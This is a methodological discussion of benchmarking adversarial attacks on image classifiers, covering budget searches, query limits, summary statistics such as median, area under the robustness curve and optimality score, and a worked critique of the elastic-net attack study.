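Stopping at the first success would make the reported computation more accurate without changing the recorded perturbation budget. It doesn't reduce the computation for an image where the attack never succeeds, since the search still covers the whole grid.

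### Many budgets or long runs

With 10,000 gradients, I-FGM can do a thousand runs of ten steps or ten runs of a thousand steps. The short runs locate the threshold very precisely, but for a weak attack. The long runs give I-FGM more chances to correct its direction, which may lower the threshold.

For example, suppose I-FGM needs a budget of 0.0204 on some image with ten steps, but only 0.0160 with 1,000. A grid search with 0.001 spacing and ten steps per run would record 0.021, and a finer grid with the same number of steps could not record less than 0.0204. Ten bisections with 1,000 steps each would record a value between 0.016 and 0.017.

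The next table shows several ways to divide the 10,000 gradients. The precision is the largest possible rounding error for a search that covers L∞ budgets from 0 to 1.

| Budgets tried | Steps per run | Precision of an even grid | Precision of bisection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 | Far finer than necessary |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | Far finer than necessary |
| 20 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.000001 |
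| 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

Ten bisections are as precise as a grid of 1,000 budgets, as long as an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. With five bisections, each run could be twice as long, but the error could be as large as 0.03, which is more than the distance for a typical CIFAR-10 image.

How long a run should be depends on the attack and the model, so ten steps might be enough for one model and far too few for another. Pintor and colleagues measured how many forward passes each attack needed to come within 10% of the result it reached after 1,000 passes. Across seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FMN needed between 5 and 34 passes under L∞. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed between 33 and 913 under L2, and on one further network it produced no usable result.

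To choose the number of steps for I-FGM, an experimenter can take a small sample of images, set the perturbation budget ε so that the attack succeeds on about half of them, and try 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps, stopping where the success rate levels off. The rest of the allowed computation can then go to the search over ε.

Mixing the two lengths may use even fewer gradients. Suppose a grid of ten-step runs first succeeds at 0.018, after 180 gradients. That success is a valid upper bound whatever the later runs find. Bisecting five times below 0.018, with 1,000 steps each time, narrows the answer to within about 0.0006. The total is 5,180 gradients, just over half the allowance.

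Scionis and colleagues faced a similar choice when they divided queries among the attacks in their ensembles, with at most 1,000 for any one run. In the 12,000-query ensemble for L1, FMN's main run received 100 queries and that of each APGD-min version received 1,000. Giving every attack the same number would have wasted most of FMN's queries.

### Enforcing a limit from outside

Asking each program to respect a query limit is unreliable, since programs count differently and some do not count at all. In AttackBench, the wrapper that Cinà and colleagues put around each model to save the best image also enforces the limit:

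1. Before each image, the wrapper sets the count to zero.
2. It adds one for every forward pass and one for every backward pass.
3. After 2,000 queries, it returns the correct class for every image and a gradient of zero.

The attack can keep running without an error, but it makes no more progress. Images in a batch may reach the limit at different times, so the wrapper keeps a separate count for each one. AttackBench runs only untargeted attacks, for which a prediction of the correct class always means the attack has failed. A targeted version would have to return some class other than the target.

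This method automatically accounts for restarts, internal searches and extra backward passes, but not for work outside the network, so Cinà and colleagues also recorded running time.

A sudden cut-off can still put some attacks at a disadvantage. FMN, for example, shrinks its steps gradually over a planned number of iterations. If an experimenter plans 2,000 iterations and the wrapper stops the attack after 1,000, the steps are still about half their original size, and the attack never makes its fine adjustments. The experimenter should therefore configure each attack for the limit in advance.

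Cinà and colleagues shortened the Carlini–Wagner attack so that its entire search over c fitted within 2,000 queries. With the usual default of 10,000 steps for each value of c, the attack would have used all its queries on the first value. If the search covers nine values, the limit would leave 111 iterations for each. The shortened attack still searches over all the values of c, but 111 iterations may be too few for a model on which it converges slowly.

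A query limit also sets only a maximum. FGM used about 60 of its 2,000 queries and could have gained little from the rest, while σ-zero used nearly all of them. Reporting the average number of queries used along with the limit shows this difference. If an attack stops at its first success, as AutoAttack does, the average also depends on the model.

### Plotting distance against queries

A low query limit favours attacks that make quick progress at first, while a high one favours attacks that start slowly but end closer to the original image. To show how attacks compare at both low and high limits, Brendel and colleagues plotted each attack's result against the number of queries used. For minimum-norm attacks, the vertical axis shows the median distance, and Pintor and colleagues call the plot a query-distortion curve.

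The curves of two attacks can cross. For L∞, Brendel and colleagues plotted accuracy at a fixed ε, and PGD was slightly ahead at first because their attack uses its first few queries to look for a starting point on the decision boundary. Their attack was generally ahead after about ten queries, so a test limited to five queries would have reversed the result.

Pintor and colleagues also condensed each curve into two numbers. These are their L2 results for untargeted attacks on a hardened MNIST network:

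| Attack | Median distance after 1,000 forward passes | Forward passes needed to come within 10% of that distance |
|---|---|---|
| FMN | 1.23 | 94 |
| BB | 1.34 | 24 |
| FAB | 1.36 | 60 |
| DDN | 1.71 | 136 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.22 | 799 |

FMN has the smallest final distance, but BB gets close to its own final distance much sooner. BB would probably be the better choice if only 24 forward passes were available.

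The right-hand column can mislead on its own because it compares each attack with that attack's final result. An attack that gets stuck early at a poor distance would look fast. The full curve avoids this by showing the distance each attack has reached after any number of passes.

Counting forward passes also shows whether an attack has finished. The Carlini–Wagner attack was still improving after almost 800 forward passes, so a limit of 1,000 may have cut it short. Pintor and colleagues ran it with nine values of c, for up to 250 iterations each. If every run used all its iterations, the attack had tried only four of the nine values when it reached 1,000. Its final distance of 4.22 is therefore weak evidence of what a complete search would have found.

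For I-FGM, the curve has to include the search over ε. If each bisection run has 100 steps, the first four runs on the earlier image, which has a threshold of 10/255, fail, so there is still no distance to plot after 400 gradients. The recorded budget is 16/255 after 500 gradients, 12/255 after 600 and 10/255 after 700, where it stays. With a limit of 400 gradients, this image would count as a failure, although a single 100-step run at the right budget can succeed. Starting the search at a larger ε would make the first success come earlier.

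More queries can only lower the smallest distance found, so a partial run is sometimes enough to decide a comparison. Scionis and colleagues use this to reject weak defences early. After 4,000 queries, one CIFAR-10 defence already had a lower L∞ robustness curve than another had after 12,000, and its remaining 8,000 queries could only have widened the gap. Similarly, if one attack has found a smaller distance after 4,000 queries than another has after 12,000, it has the smaller distance at every query limit in between.

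Published curves often leave out the queries used for tuning. At each point on the curve, Pintor and colleagues used the best of their 10 to 16 runs per image, so a distance plotted at 100 forward passes can represent up to 1,600. Brendel and colleagues also chose the best settings separately for each point. Both sets of curves show how well each attack can do with the right settings for that number of queries already found. An experimenter who starts with an unfamiliar model also needs queries to find those settings.

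## Summarising the results when some attacks fail

For each image, a search over ε gives either a distance, which is the smallest successful budget, or a failure. Testing two attacks on 1,000 images produces two lists of 1,000 entries, and papers usually reduce each list to one or two numbers. Which attack looks better can depend on the summary used, especially on how it handles failures.

The success rate at a stated ε can easily include failed searches, because each one counts as a distance above ε. The drawback is that someone has to choose ε. An average distance avoids that choice but requires a distance for every image, and a failed search does not produce one.

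### The mean over successful attacks

One solution is to average the distance over successful attacks only and report the success rate beside it. Carlini and Wagner do this, as do Chen and colleagues. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) does the same, on the grounds that "distortion makes no sense for a failure".

Such a mean covers only the images that the attack managed to break, and these tend to be the easy ones. Suppose that attacks C and D have these smallest successful budgets:

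| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean over successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack C | 0.02 | 0.03 | Fails | Fails | Fails | 0.025 |
| Attack D | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.060 |

D never needs a larger budget than C, and it breaks three images that C cannot. D's mean budget is still more than twice C's, because C's mean leaves out the three hardest images. Improving C can even make its mean worse. If C also broke image 3 at a budget of 0.10, its mean would double to 0.05.

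In an early example from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), an attack that brightened pixels succeeded 97.1% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels in successful attempts. A version that darkened pixels changed only 3.62% in successful attempts, but it succeeded just 64.7% of the time. The paper also gives the brightening attack's average over all attempts, 4.44%, which is hard to interpret because the size of a failed perturbation shows only where the attack stopped.

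At a minimum, experimenters should report the success rate next to every mean. If both attacks succeed on every image, the means cover the same images and are comparable. If the rates differ, readers can see that the means cover different images, but they still don't know which attack is better.

A second remedy is to average over only the images that both attacks broke. C and D both broke images 1 and 2, where C's mean is 0.025 and D's is 0.02, so D is ahead. This comparison leaves out the harder images for both attacks, so it should include a count of the images that remain. It also works best for two attacks at a time, because in a table of ten, any image the weakest attack failed to break would be left out for all the others.

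### The median with failures counted as infinite

A third remedy is to keep every image and count each failure as an infinite distance. One failure makes the mean infinite, but the median stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images. D's median is 0.05 and C's is infinite.

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) followed this rule and gave images that the model already misclassified a distance of 0. The median distance is then the budget at which the model's accuracy falls to 50%, and nobody has to choose a threshold. This helps with the paper's L∞ results, where a threshold of 0.3 favours an earlier defence but 0.35 would have favoured one of the paper's own models.

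The median depends only on the easier half of the images. In the earlier five-image example, both attacks succeed on every image. Attack A needs perturbations of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.09 and 0.12, and attack B needs 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06. B has the smaller mean (0.048 against 0.054), but A has the smaller median (0.03 against 0.05). A's median would still be 0.03 if it needed perturbations ten times as large on images 4 and 5, or failed on both. The 90th percentile, reported alongside the median, would also reflect the harder images, and it is finite for any attack that succeeds on more than 90% of all images.

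Weak attacks may not have a usable median. When Brendel and colleagues compared attacks that change few pixels, two of the older ones did not always find enough adversarial examples to give an overall score. Conversely, if a model misclassifies more than half of its clean images, every untargeted attack on it has a median of 0. Attacking only correctly classified images avoids this.

Some papers replace infinity with a large finite number. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) tests attacks on models that label every pixel, and counts an attack as failed if it succeeds on fewer than 99% of the pixels. Each failure gets an L∞ distance of 1, the largest possible, so the paper can report a mean as well as a median. The mean is then very sensitive to failures. An attack that needs a distance of 0.004 on each of 99 images and fails on one more has a mean of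 about 0.014, and more than two thirds of that comes from the single failure.

### The area under the robustness curve

The full robustness curve avoids most of these problems because it uses every distance and shows the failures too. But a paper with 20 attacks and 10 models would have 200 curves, and readers can't easily rank attacks by eye when the curves cross. The area under each curve summarises it as a single number, and a smaller area means a stronger attack.

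The full area under the curve equals the mean distance, provided that already misclassified images count as 0. With N images, an image with distance d raises the curve by 1/N at every budget from 0 up to d, so it adds d/N to the area. Adding up these contributions gives the mean. The full areas for A and B are therefore 0.054 and 0.048, the same as their means.

If the attack fails on any image, the full area is infinite, so the experimenter has to measure the area only up to some limit. Failures and distances above the limit then count as the limit. With a limit of 0.06, A's last two distances count as 0.06, and its area falls to 0.036. B's area stays at 0.048 because none of its distances exceeds 0.06.

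Changing the limit has reversed the order of A and B. A has the smaller area for any limit between 0.01 and 0.09, and B has the smaller area above 0.09. At exactly 0.09 the areas are equal, although the curves are very different. Scionis and colleagues give a similar warning about comparing defences by area, because the area does not show whether a defence does better at small or large perturbations.

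### The optimality score

Areas from different models are hard to combine, because a robust model leaves a large area under every attack's curve. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues therefore compare each attack with the best result that a whole pool of attacks achieved on the same model:

1. For each image, take the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found, and draw the curve for these distances.
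2. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this best curve reaches zero.
3. Measure the area under the attack's own curve and under the best curve, both from 0 to ε₀.
4. Calculate the optimality score:

score = (ρ · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ · ε₀ − area under the best curve),

where ρ is the model's accuracy on clean images. The product ρ · ε₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds below ε₀ on an image the model classifies correctly, so such an attack scores 0. An attack whose curve coincides with the best one scores 1. The formula printed in AttackBench has ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ, but the accompanying text makes clear that it means clean accuracy, and Scionis and colleagues write ρ(0).

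Suppose A and B are the whole pool and the model classifies all five clean images correctly, so ρ = 1. The smallest distances are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06, so ε₀ = 0.06 and the best area is 0.034. A's score is (0.06 − 0.036) / (0.06 − 0.034) ≈ 0.92, and B's is (0.06 − 0.048) / (0.06 − 0.034) ≈ 0.46.

| Summary | Attack A | Attack B | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.054 | 0.048 | B |
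| Median distance | 0.03 | 0.05 | A |
| Area up to 0.06 | 0.036 | 0.048 | A |
| Optimality score | 0.92 | 0.46 | A |

B has a slightly better mean but only half of A's score. The reason is easier to see image by image. An attack earns credit on an image for every bit by which its distance falls below ε₀, and no credit if the distance is ε₀ or more:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Total |
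|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Attack B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Best of both | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.13 |

Dividing the totals gives the same scores, 0.12/0.13 and 0.06/0.13. A needs 0.03 more than ε₀ on image 4 and twice ε₀ on image 5, but these two images together lower its total by only 0.01. The first three images lower B's total by 0.07. The easiest images have the most weight, and the hardest has none because its best distance is ε₀.

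An attack can therefore score well despite failing on many hard images. In Cinà and colleagues' L0 results for one CIFAR-10 network, VFGA scored 0.875 with a success rate of 86.7%, while PDPGD, another minimum-norm attack, scored 0.509 with 99.7%. AttackBench lists the unlimited success rate next to the score so readers can spot such cases.

ε₀ also depends on a single image. Suppose the test had a sixth image on which A and B both need 0.2. The two attacks are equally good on it, so it should not affect their order. But ε₀ rises to 0.2, A's large distances no longer exceed the cut-off, and the scores become 0.88 for A and 0.92 for B. Once ε₀ is at least as large as every distance in the test, the score ranks attacks in the same order as their mean distances. If the whole pool fails on some image, the best curve never reaches zero and the experimenter has to set ε₀ by hand.

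A large ε₀ also brings the scores closer together. If the sixth image needed 1.0, A and B would score 0.98 and 0.99. In the L∞ tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack and the 12,000-query ensemble both scored above 0.98 on all 13 held-out defences. Differences in the third decimal place can still matter. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack scored 0.9955 and the ensemble 0.9937, yet AutoAttack broke nine more images in 1,000 at the standard budget.

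The last weakness is that the score depends on which attacks are in the pool. Suppose we add a third attack, which breaks image 5 at 0.05 but fails on every other image. The best distance on image 5 drops to 0.05, and so does ε₀. A's score rises from 0.92 to 1 and B's falls from 0.46 to 0.22, although neither attack has changed. Cinà and colleagues describe 1 as the score of an attack that always finds the smallest perturbation in the pool, but A scores 1 here while needing 0.09 and 0.12 on two images that other attacks break at 0.05. A scores exactly 1 because images 4 and 5 tie, which would be rare in a large test, but smaller shifts of this kind could happen whenever a new attack improves the best curve.

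AttackBench recalculates all its scores in that case, using stored results instead of rerunning the old attacks. Scores from different pools of attacks are not comparable, so a 0.98 from Cinà and colleagues, who built their best curves from more than 100 implementations, is not equivalent to a 0.98 from Scionis and colleagues, who built theirs from seven attacks with restarts and targeted runs.

### Comparing two attacks image by image

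All these summaries condense each attack's list before comparing the attacks. If both attacks have run on the same images, an experimenter can compare them image by image. A needs a smaller perturbation than B on images 1 to 3, by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, and a larger one on images 4 and 5, by 0.04 and 0.06. A wins on three images and loses on two, but B has the smaller mean because A's losses add up to more than its wins. Counting wins also works when some attacks fail, since a success beats a failure and two failures tie.

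Pairing helps because the distance needed usually varies far more between images than between attacks. Suppose distances in a test range from 0.005 to 0.1, and one attack needs 5% less than the other on every image. The means also differ by 5%, which looks negligible beside the spread in each list, but the paired results show that the same attack needed the smaller distance every time.

The same applies to success rates. Suppose attack X breaks 520 of 1,000 images at some ε and attack Y breaks 500. Here are two ways this could happen:

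| | Both succeed | Only X succeeds | Only Y succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 500 | 20 | 0 | 520 |
| Second case | 370 | 150 | 130 | 650 |

In the first case, X is almost certainly the stronger attack, because it succeeded on all 20 images where only one attack did. In the second, X alone broke 150 images and Y alone broke 130, a difference that could easily be chance. Y is still worth running in the second case because it breaks those 130 images that X misses, but it adds nothing in the first. When testing a defence, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the last column, which takes the best attack on each image instead of the best attack overall.

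A paired bootstrap shows how much the difference between two attacks might vary with another sample of images. The experimenter draws 1,000 images at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps both attacks' results for each image together. They then calculate the difference in the chosen summary, which can be a mean, median or area. They repeat both steps several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. If the range excludes zero, the choice of images probably doesn't explain the result.

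Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, used pairing to study L1 attacks that also cap the change to any single input value. Whenever a capped attack succeeded, they ran the uncapped attack on the same image, with a budget equal to the L1 size of the capped perturbation, and compared the two perturbations. Since this test included only images that the capped attack had broken, they did not treat the uncapped attack's success rate on those images as a rate for the whole dataset.

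### Easiest, random and hardest targets

Because each image has several possible targets, an experimenter running targeted attacks also has to decide whether to report the best case (the easiest target), the average case or the worst case (the hardest target). On CIFAR-10, finding the best or worst case means attacking all nine wrong classes for each image, while the average case requires only one random class per image.

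The best case is close to an untargeted attack, which Carlini and Wagner describe as a faster but often less accurate way to attack every class and keep the closest result. They also note that if a model is 80% accurate, the best-case distance is 0 on 20% of the images.

Trying every target on ImageNet takes a lot of computation because each image has 999 wrong classes. Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 of them, and Chen and colleagues sampled nine. A smaller sample is more likely to miss the easiest and hardest targets, so its best-case distance tends to be too large and its worst-case distance too small. Best-case and worst-case distances from these two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same attack.

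Failures affect the three cases differently. Suppose an attack on an image needs a distance of 0.02 for one target and 0.05 for another, and fails on a third. The best case is 0.02 and the worst case is a failure. A program that discards failures before taking the largest distance would report a worst case of 0.05 and make the attack look stronger than it is.

An attack fails on an image in the best case only if it misses every target, and in the worst case if it misses any of them. If an attack had an independent 80% chance of reaching each of nine targets, it would succeed on almost every image in the best case but on only 13% in the worst case. In real attacks, failures probably cluster on the same hard images, which makes the gap smaller. The worst case still has the lowest success rate of the three, so its mean over successes leaves out the most images.

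Carlini and Wagner's test of different losses on MNIST shows how misleading this can be. The table gives the mean L2 distance over successes, with the success rate in brackets, for their usual loss, which compares logits, and for a similar one that compares probabilities:

| Loss | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin between logits | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
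| Margin between probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |

The hardest target for an image needs at least as large a change as the easiest, so the mean should rise from left to right. With the probability loss, the mean falls because more attacks fail and drop out of the average. In the worst case, the probability loss fails on 82% of the images, yet its mean is less than half that of the logit loss.

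## The elastic-net study as a worked case

The study that introduced the elastic-net attack (EAD) is a useful case because its supplement gives the search grids, the gradient totals and the results for every kind of target. In 2017, Chen and colleagues wanted to show that EAD succeeds as often as the Carlini–Wagner attack and needs much smaller L1 changes than the L1 versions of FGM and I-FGM. Their result therefore depends heavily on how well they tuned those baselines.

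Chen and colleagues ran only targeted attacks on undefended networks, using 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. Their main results use a random target for each image, and the supplement adds results for the easiest and hardest targets.

EAD and the Carlini–Wagner attack each tried nine values of c with 1,000 iterations per value, or 9,000 gradients. For FGM and I-FGM, Chen and colleagues took the code from CleverHans, a library of attacks, and added a grid search over ε for each image and target:

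| Norm | Smallest ε | Largest ε | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| L2 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 |
| L1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

Each grid has 1,000 budgets. I-FGM took ten steps, the library's default, at each budget, so a full search computed 10,000 gradients. Chen and colleagues chose the spacing so that this total would exceed the 9,000 gradients computed by their own attack, EAD. They chose the range to cover the distances that EAD and the Carlini–Wagner attack had needed.

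### Results for random targets

The next table compares the attacks in each norm. I-FGM has a version for each of the three norms (I-FGM-L1, I-FGM-L2 and I-FGM-L∞), and the Carlini–Wagner attack is the L2 version throughout. EAD appears twice because Chen and colleagues used two rules for choosing among its successful images. The elastic-net rule keeps the image with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the L1 rule keeps the one with the smallest L1 change.

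| Average distance in | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | I-FGM-L∞ | 0.227 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| L∞ | Carlini–Wagner | 0.514 | 0.044 | 0.030 |
| L2 | I-FGM-L2 | 2.410 | 0.489 | 2.358 |
| L2 | Carlini–Wagner | 1.972 | 0.392 | 0.705 |
| L1 | I-FGM-L1 | 32.94 | 17.53 | 526.4 (77% success) |
| L1 | Carlini–Wagner | 22.46 | 13.62 | 232.2 |
| L1 | EAD, elastic-net rule | 17.40 | 8.18 | 69.5 |
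| L1 | EAD, L1 rule | 14.11 | 6.07 | 40.9 |

Every attack in the table succeeded on all images, except I-FGM-L1 on ImageNet. Among the attacks that succeeded on every image, I-FGM-L∞ had the smallest L∞ distance on all three datasets. I-FGM-L2's perturbations were larger in L2 distance than the Carlini–Wagner attack's, by about 22% on MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10, and were more than three times as large on ImageNet.

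With the elastic-net rule, EAD's average L1 distance was lower than I-FGM-L1's by 47% on MNIST, 53% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on ImageNet. With the L1 rule, it was lower by 57%, 65% and 92%. The L1 rule is the better match for an L1 baseline because the elastic-net rule, with β at 0.001, mostly selects for small L2 distance. On MNIST, the L1 term is about 0.02 and the L2 term is about 4.

FGM did far worse, succeeding on 35% to 43% of MNIST images, 43% to 52% of CIFAR-10 images and 1% to 3% of ImageNet images, depending on the norm.

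### Why each attack needs its own norm

Three of the attacks on MNIST show how much the ranking depends on the norm:

| Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGM-L∞ | 71.39 | 3.472 | **0.227** |
| Carlini–Wagner | 22.46 | **1.972** | 0.514 |
| EAD, L1 rule | **14.11** | 2.211 | 0.768 |

Each attack has the smallest distance in the norm it was designed for. I-FGM-L∞ is the best of the three in L∞ and the worst in the other two norms. An L∞ budget limits only the largest change to any pixel, so the attack can change almost every pixel by the full amount and stay within the budget. Its average L1 distance divided by its average L∞ distance is about 314, which is roughly how many pixels it would change if it changed each by the maximum. For EAD the ratio is about 18.

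For I-FGM-L∞, the search over ε minimises the L∞ budget without regard to L1 or L2, so a large L1 distance is not evidence that the attack is weak. The useful comparison is with another attack that minimises L∞.

Rules that fix the norm have the same effect. A contest to attack a hardened MNIST network let each pixel change by at most 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017) pointed out in *Breaking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* that this limit discourages attacks designed for other norms. Even on the undefended MNIST network, EAD's average L∞ distance with the L1 rule was 0.768, more than twice the limit.

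The elastic-net study leaves out Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack, so I-FGM has no strong competitor in that norm. In their 2016 tests on Inception v3 with random targets, Carlini and Wagner reported an average L∞ distance of 0.006 for their attack and 0.010 for I-FGM, which succeeded on 99% of images. I-FGM's lead in the elastic-net study therefore shows that it beat attacks designed for other norms, not that it was the best L∞ attack available.

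### How much of EAD's lead comes from its L1 penalty

The Carlini–Wagner attack does not optimize for L1 distance, yet its perturbations had a smaller L1 distance than those of I-FGM-L1 on all three datasets. This suggests that I-FGM-L1 was a weak L1 baseline even with a search over ε.

The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the same objective as EAD without the L1 penalty, so it can help separate the penalty's contribution to EAD's lead over I-FGM-L1. On MNIST, the L1 distance is 32.94 for I-FGM-L1, 22.46 for Carlini–Wagner and 17.40 for EAD with the elastic-net rule. Carlini–Wagner therefore achieves about two-thirds of the total reduction without the L1 penalty. The share is similar on ImageNet and about two-fifths on CIFAR-10. This split is approximate because the two attacks also use different optimisers, but comparing EAD with I-FGM-L1 alone would have overstated the effect of the L1 penalty.

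I-FGM-L1 also had no advantage over I-FGM-L2 in L1 distance. On CIFAR-10 with the easiest targets, its average L1 distance was 7.91, compared with 7.59 for I-FGM-L2. The two versions scale the same gradient and so follow nearly the same path. Rounding probably explains the difference. The L1 grid's spacing of 1 adds about 0.5 to the average L1 distance, and the finer L2 grid adds the equivalent of about 0.17, so we would expect a gap of about 0.33, close to the actual gap of 0.32.

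Chen and colleagues also tuned EAD's β, trying eight nonzero values on MNIST and CIFAR-10 before choosing 0.001, but reported no similar tests of the number of steps in I-FGM. Their choice of β was moderate, though, since β = 0.01 would have lowered the L1 distance on MNIST under the L1 rule from 14.11 to 11.69, while increasing the L2 and L∞ distances.

### A grid that ended too soon

On ImageNet, I-FGM-L1 failed on 23% of images with random targets, while I-FGM-L2 succeeded on all of them. The most likely reason is that the L1 grid ended at 1,000.

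Because the two versions follow nearly the same path, the results of I-FGM-L2 indicate how far I-FGM-L1 would have had to go. These are the ImageNet results for both, with all distances measured in L1:

| Target | I-FGM-L1: success | I-FGM-L1: L1 distance | I-FGM-L2: success | I-FGM-L2: L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 98% | 292 | 100% | 315 |
| Random | 77% | 526 | 100% | 774 |
| Hardest | 34% | 696 | 96% | 1,326 |

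For the hardest targets, the average successful change made by I-FGM-L2, measured in L1, was larger than any budget on the L1 grid. On ImageNet, the attack's L1 distances were about 330 times its L2 distances, so the L2 grid's maximum of 10 was equivalent to about 3,300 in L1. The L1 grid used for I-FGM-L1 ended at less than a third of that. This limit probably accounts for most of I-FGM-L1's failures, although only a rerun with larger L1 budgets could confirm it.

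The search range of 1,000 comfortably covers the new attacks. For the hardest targets, the average L1 distance was 330 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 160 for EAD with the elastic-net rule. But the range should cover what the baseline needs, since the search is meant to help the baseline.

The short grid lowered I-FGM-L1's success rate but also made its average distance look better, because the hardest images dropped out of the average. If we use I-FGM-L2's average of 774 as a stand-in for a complete L1 search, EAD's reduction on ImageNet rises from 87% to 91%. So the reported 87% probably understates the reduction relative to this baseline with ten steps.

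### An average over one image

FGM's results on ImageNet show the same selection effect in its most extreme form:

| Attack | Success rate | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM-L1 | 1% | 61 | 0.187 | 0.007 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 |
| I-FGM-L∞ | 100% | 864.2 | 2.079 | 0.010 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 100% | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 |

FGM-L1's averages come from the one image out of 100 on which it succeeded, and that image happened to be very easy to push into its target class. A reader who ignored the success rates would conclude that FGM-L1 was the best attack in L2 and L∞ and second only to EAD in L1.

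FGM-L2 also succeeded on one image, but with an L2 distance of 6.823, about 36 times FGM-L1's 0.187. This is odd because the two attacks move along the same line, and the L2 grid included budgets near 0.187. If both had been run on the same images with the same targets, FGM-L2 should also have succeeded near 0.187, unless success there requires a very narrow range of budgets. The most likely explanation is that each attack had its own random targets.

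Another set of results points the same way. Chen and colleagues ran an optimiser based on the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST with three very small values of β, which should have made almost no difference. The average L1 distances were:

| β | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.93 | 22.46 | 32.30 |
| 0.00001 | 13.92 | 22.66 | 32.33 |
| 0.0001 | 13.91 | 23.11 | 32.32 |

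The results for the easiest and hardest targets hardly change, while those for random targets vary by about 3%. Drawing new random targets for each run would produce this pattern. If the targets were redrawn, the random-target results cannot support an image-by-image comparison, and differences of a few percent on MNIST could be due to chance. Chance could matter more on ImageNet, with a tenth as many images. The main gaps between EAD and I-FGM are much too large to be due to chance.

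### What the 10,000 gradients bought

The published search code, from Sharma and Carlini (2017), in *ifgm.py*, tries the budgets from smallest to largest and saves each image's first success. Dividing I-FGM's average distance by the grid spacing and multiplying by ten steps therefore gives a rough count of the gradients it needed. For random targets, the estimates are:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
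|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGM-L∞ | 2,270 | 180 | 100 |
| I-FGM-L2 | 2,410 | 490 | 2,360 |
| I-FGM-L1 | 330 | 180 | 5,260, successes only |

These figures are inferred from the averages, and they are slightly too low where clipping made the change smaller than its budget. On ImageNet, I-FGM-L∞ needed only about ten grid steps, so rounding up to the next 0.001 adds about 5% to the average. The grid was therefore rather coarse for this attack, even though most of it was unused.

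The code processes images in groups and keeps computing gradients for every image in a group until the attack has succeeded on all of them or the grid ends. If the attack never succeeds on one image, the code computes the full 10,000 gradients for every image in that group, even though the extra gradients don't change the results for the others.

The 9,000 gradients for the other attacks may also be a maximum. The code published with *StrAttack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) includes a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that by default checks the loss every 100 iterations and stops early if it has fallen by less than 0.01%. If the elastic-net study used the same option, the Carlini–Wagner attack sometimes computed fewer gradients than its stated total.

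To save computation, Chen and colleagues suggest in the instructions for their code that EAD users set c to one large value instead of searching for it. A run of 1,000 iterations would then take only 1,000 gradients. The main comparison does not show how EAD would do against I-FGM with so few gradients.

The attacks also differed in run length. EAD could take up to 1,000 consecutive gradient steps on one image, while I-FGM took at most ten before restarting from the original.

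### What ten steps left open

The search over ε removed the handicap of a shared budget. On CIFAR-10, I-FGM-L∞ needed an average budget of 0.008 for the easiest targets and 0.032 for the hardest, so no single budget would have suited both.

The search also makes FGM's poor results more convincing. FGM-L∞ failed on 57% of MNIST images even though the L∞ grid ran up to the largest possible change, so a single gradient was not enough for those targets and a different ε could hardly have helped.

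For I-FGM, the search cannot separate a weak method from a run that was too short. One sign that the runs were too short is that I-FGM-L2 fell further behind the Carlini–Wagner attack as the targets became harder. The table shows how much larger its average L2 distance was:

| Target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 12% | 7% | 86% |
| Random | 22% | 25% | 234% |
| Hardest | 36% | 51% | 319% |

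Harder targets need larger budgets, and because I-FGM takes ten steps, a larger budget makes each step longer. The gradient is then less likely to stay accurate over the whole step. This would produce the pattern in the table, though other weaknesses of I-FGM, such as its loss function, could contribute.

Carlini and Wagner's earlier study offers a rough check. Their I-FGM search used steps of 1/256, so a change of 0.26 takes at least 67 steps. Here are the results of the two studies on MNIST with the hardest targets:

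| Attack | Carlini and Wagner | Elastic-net study | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 distance | 2.60 | 2.64 | 1.5% |
| I-FGM, L∞ distance | 0.26 | 0.348 | 34% |

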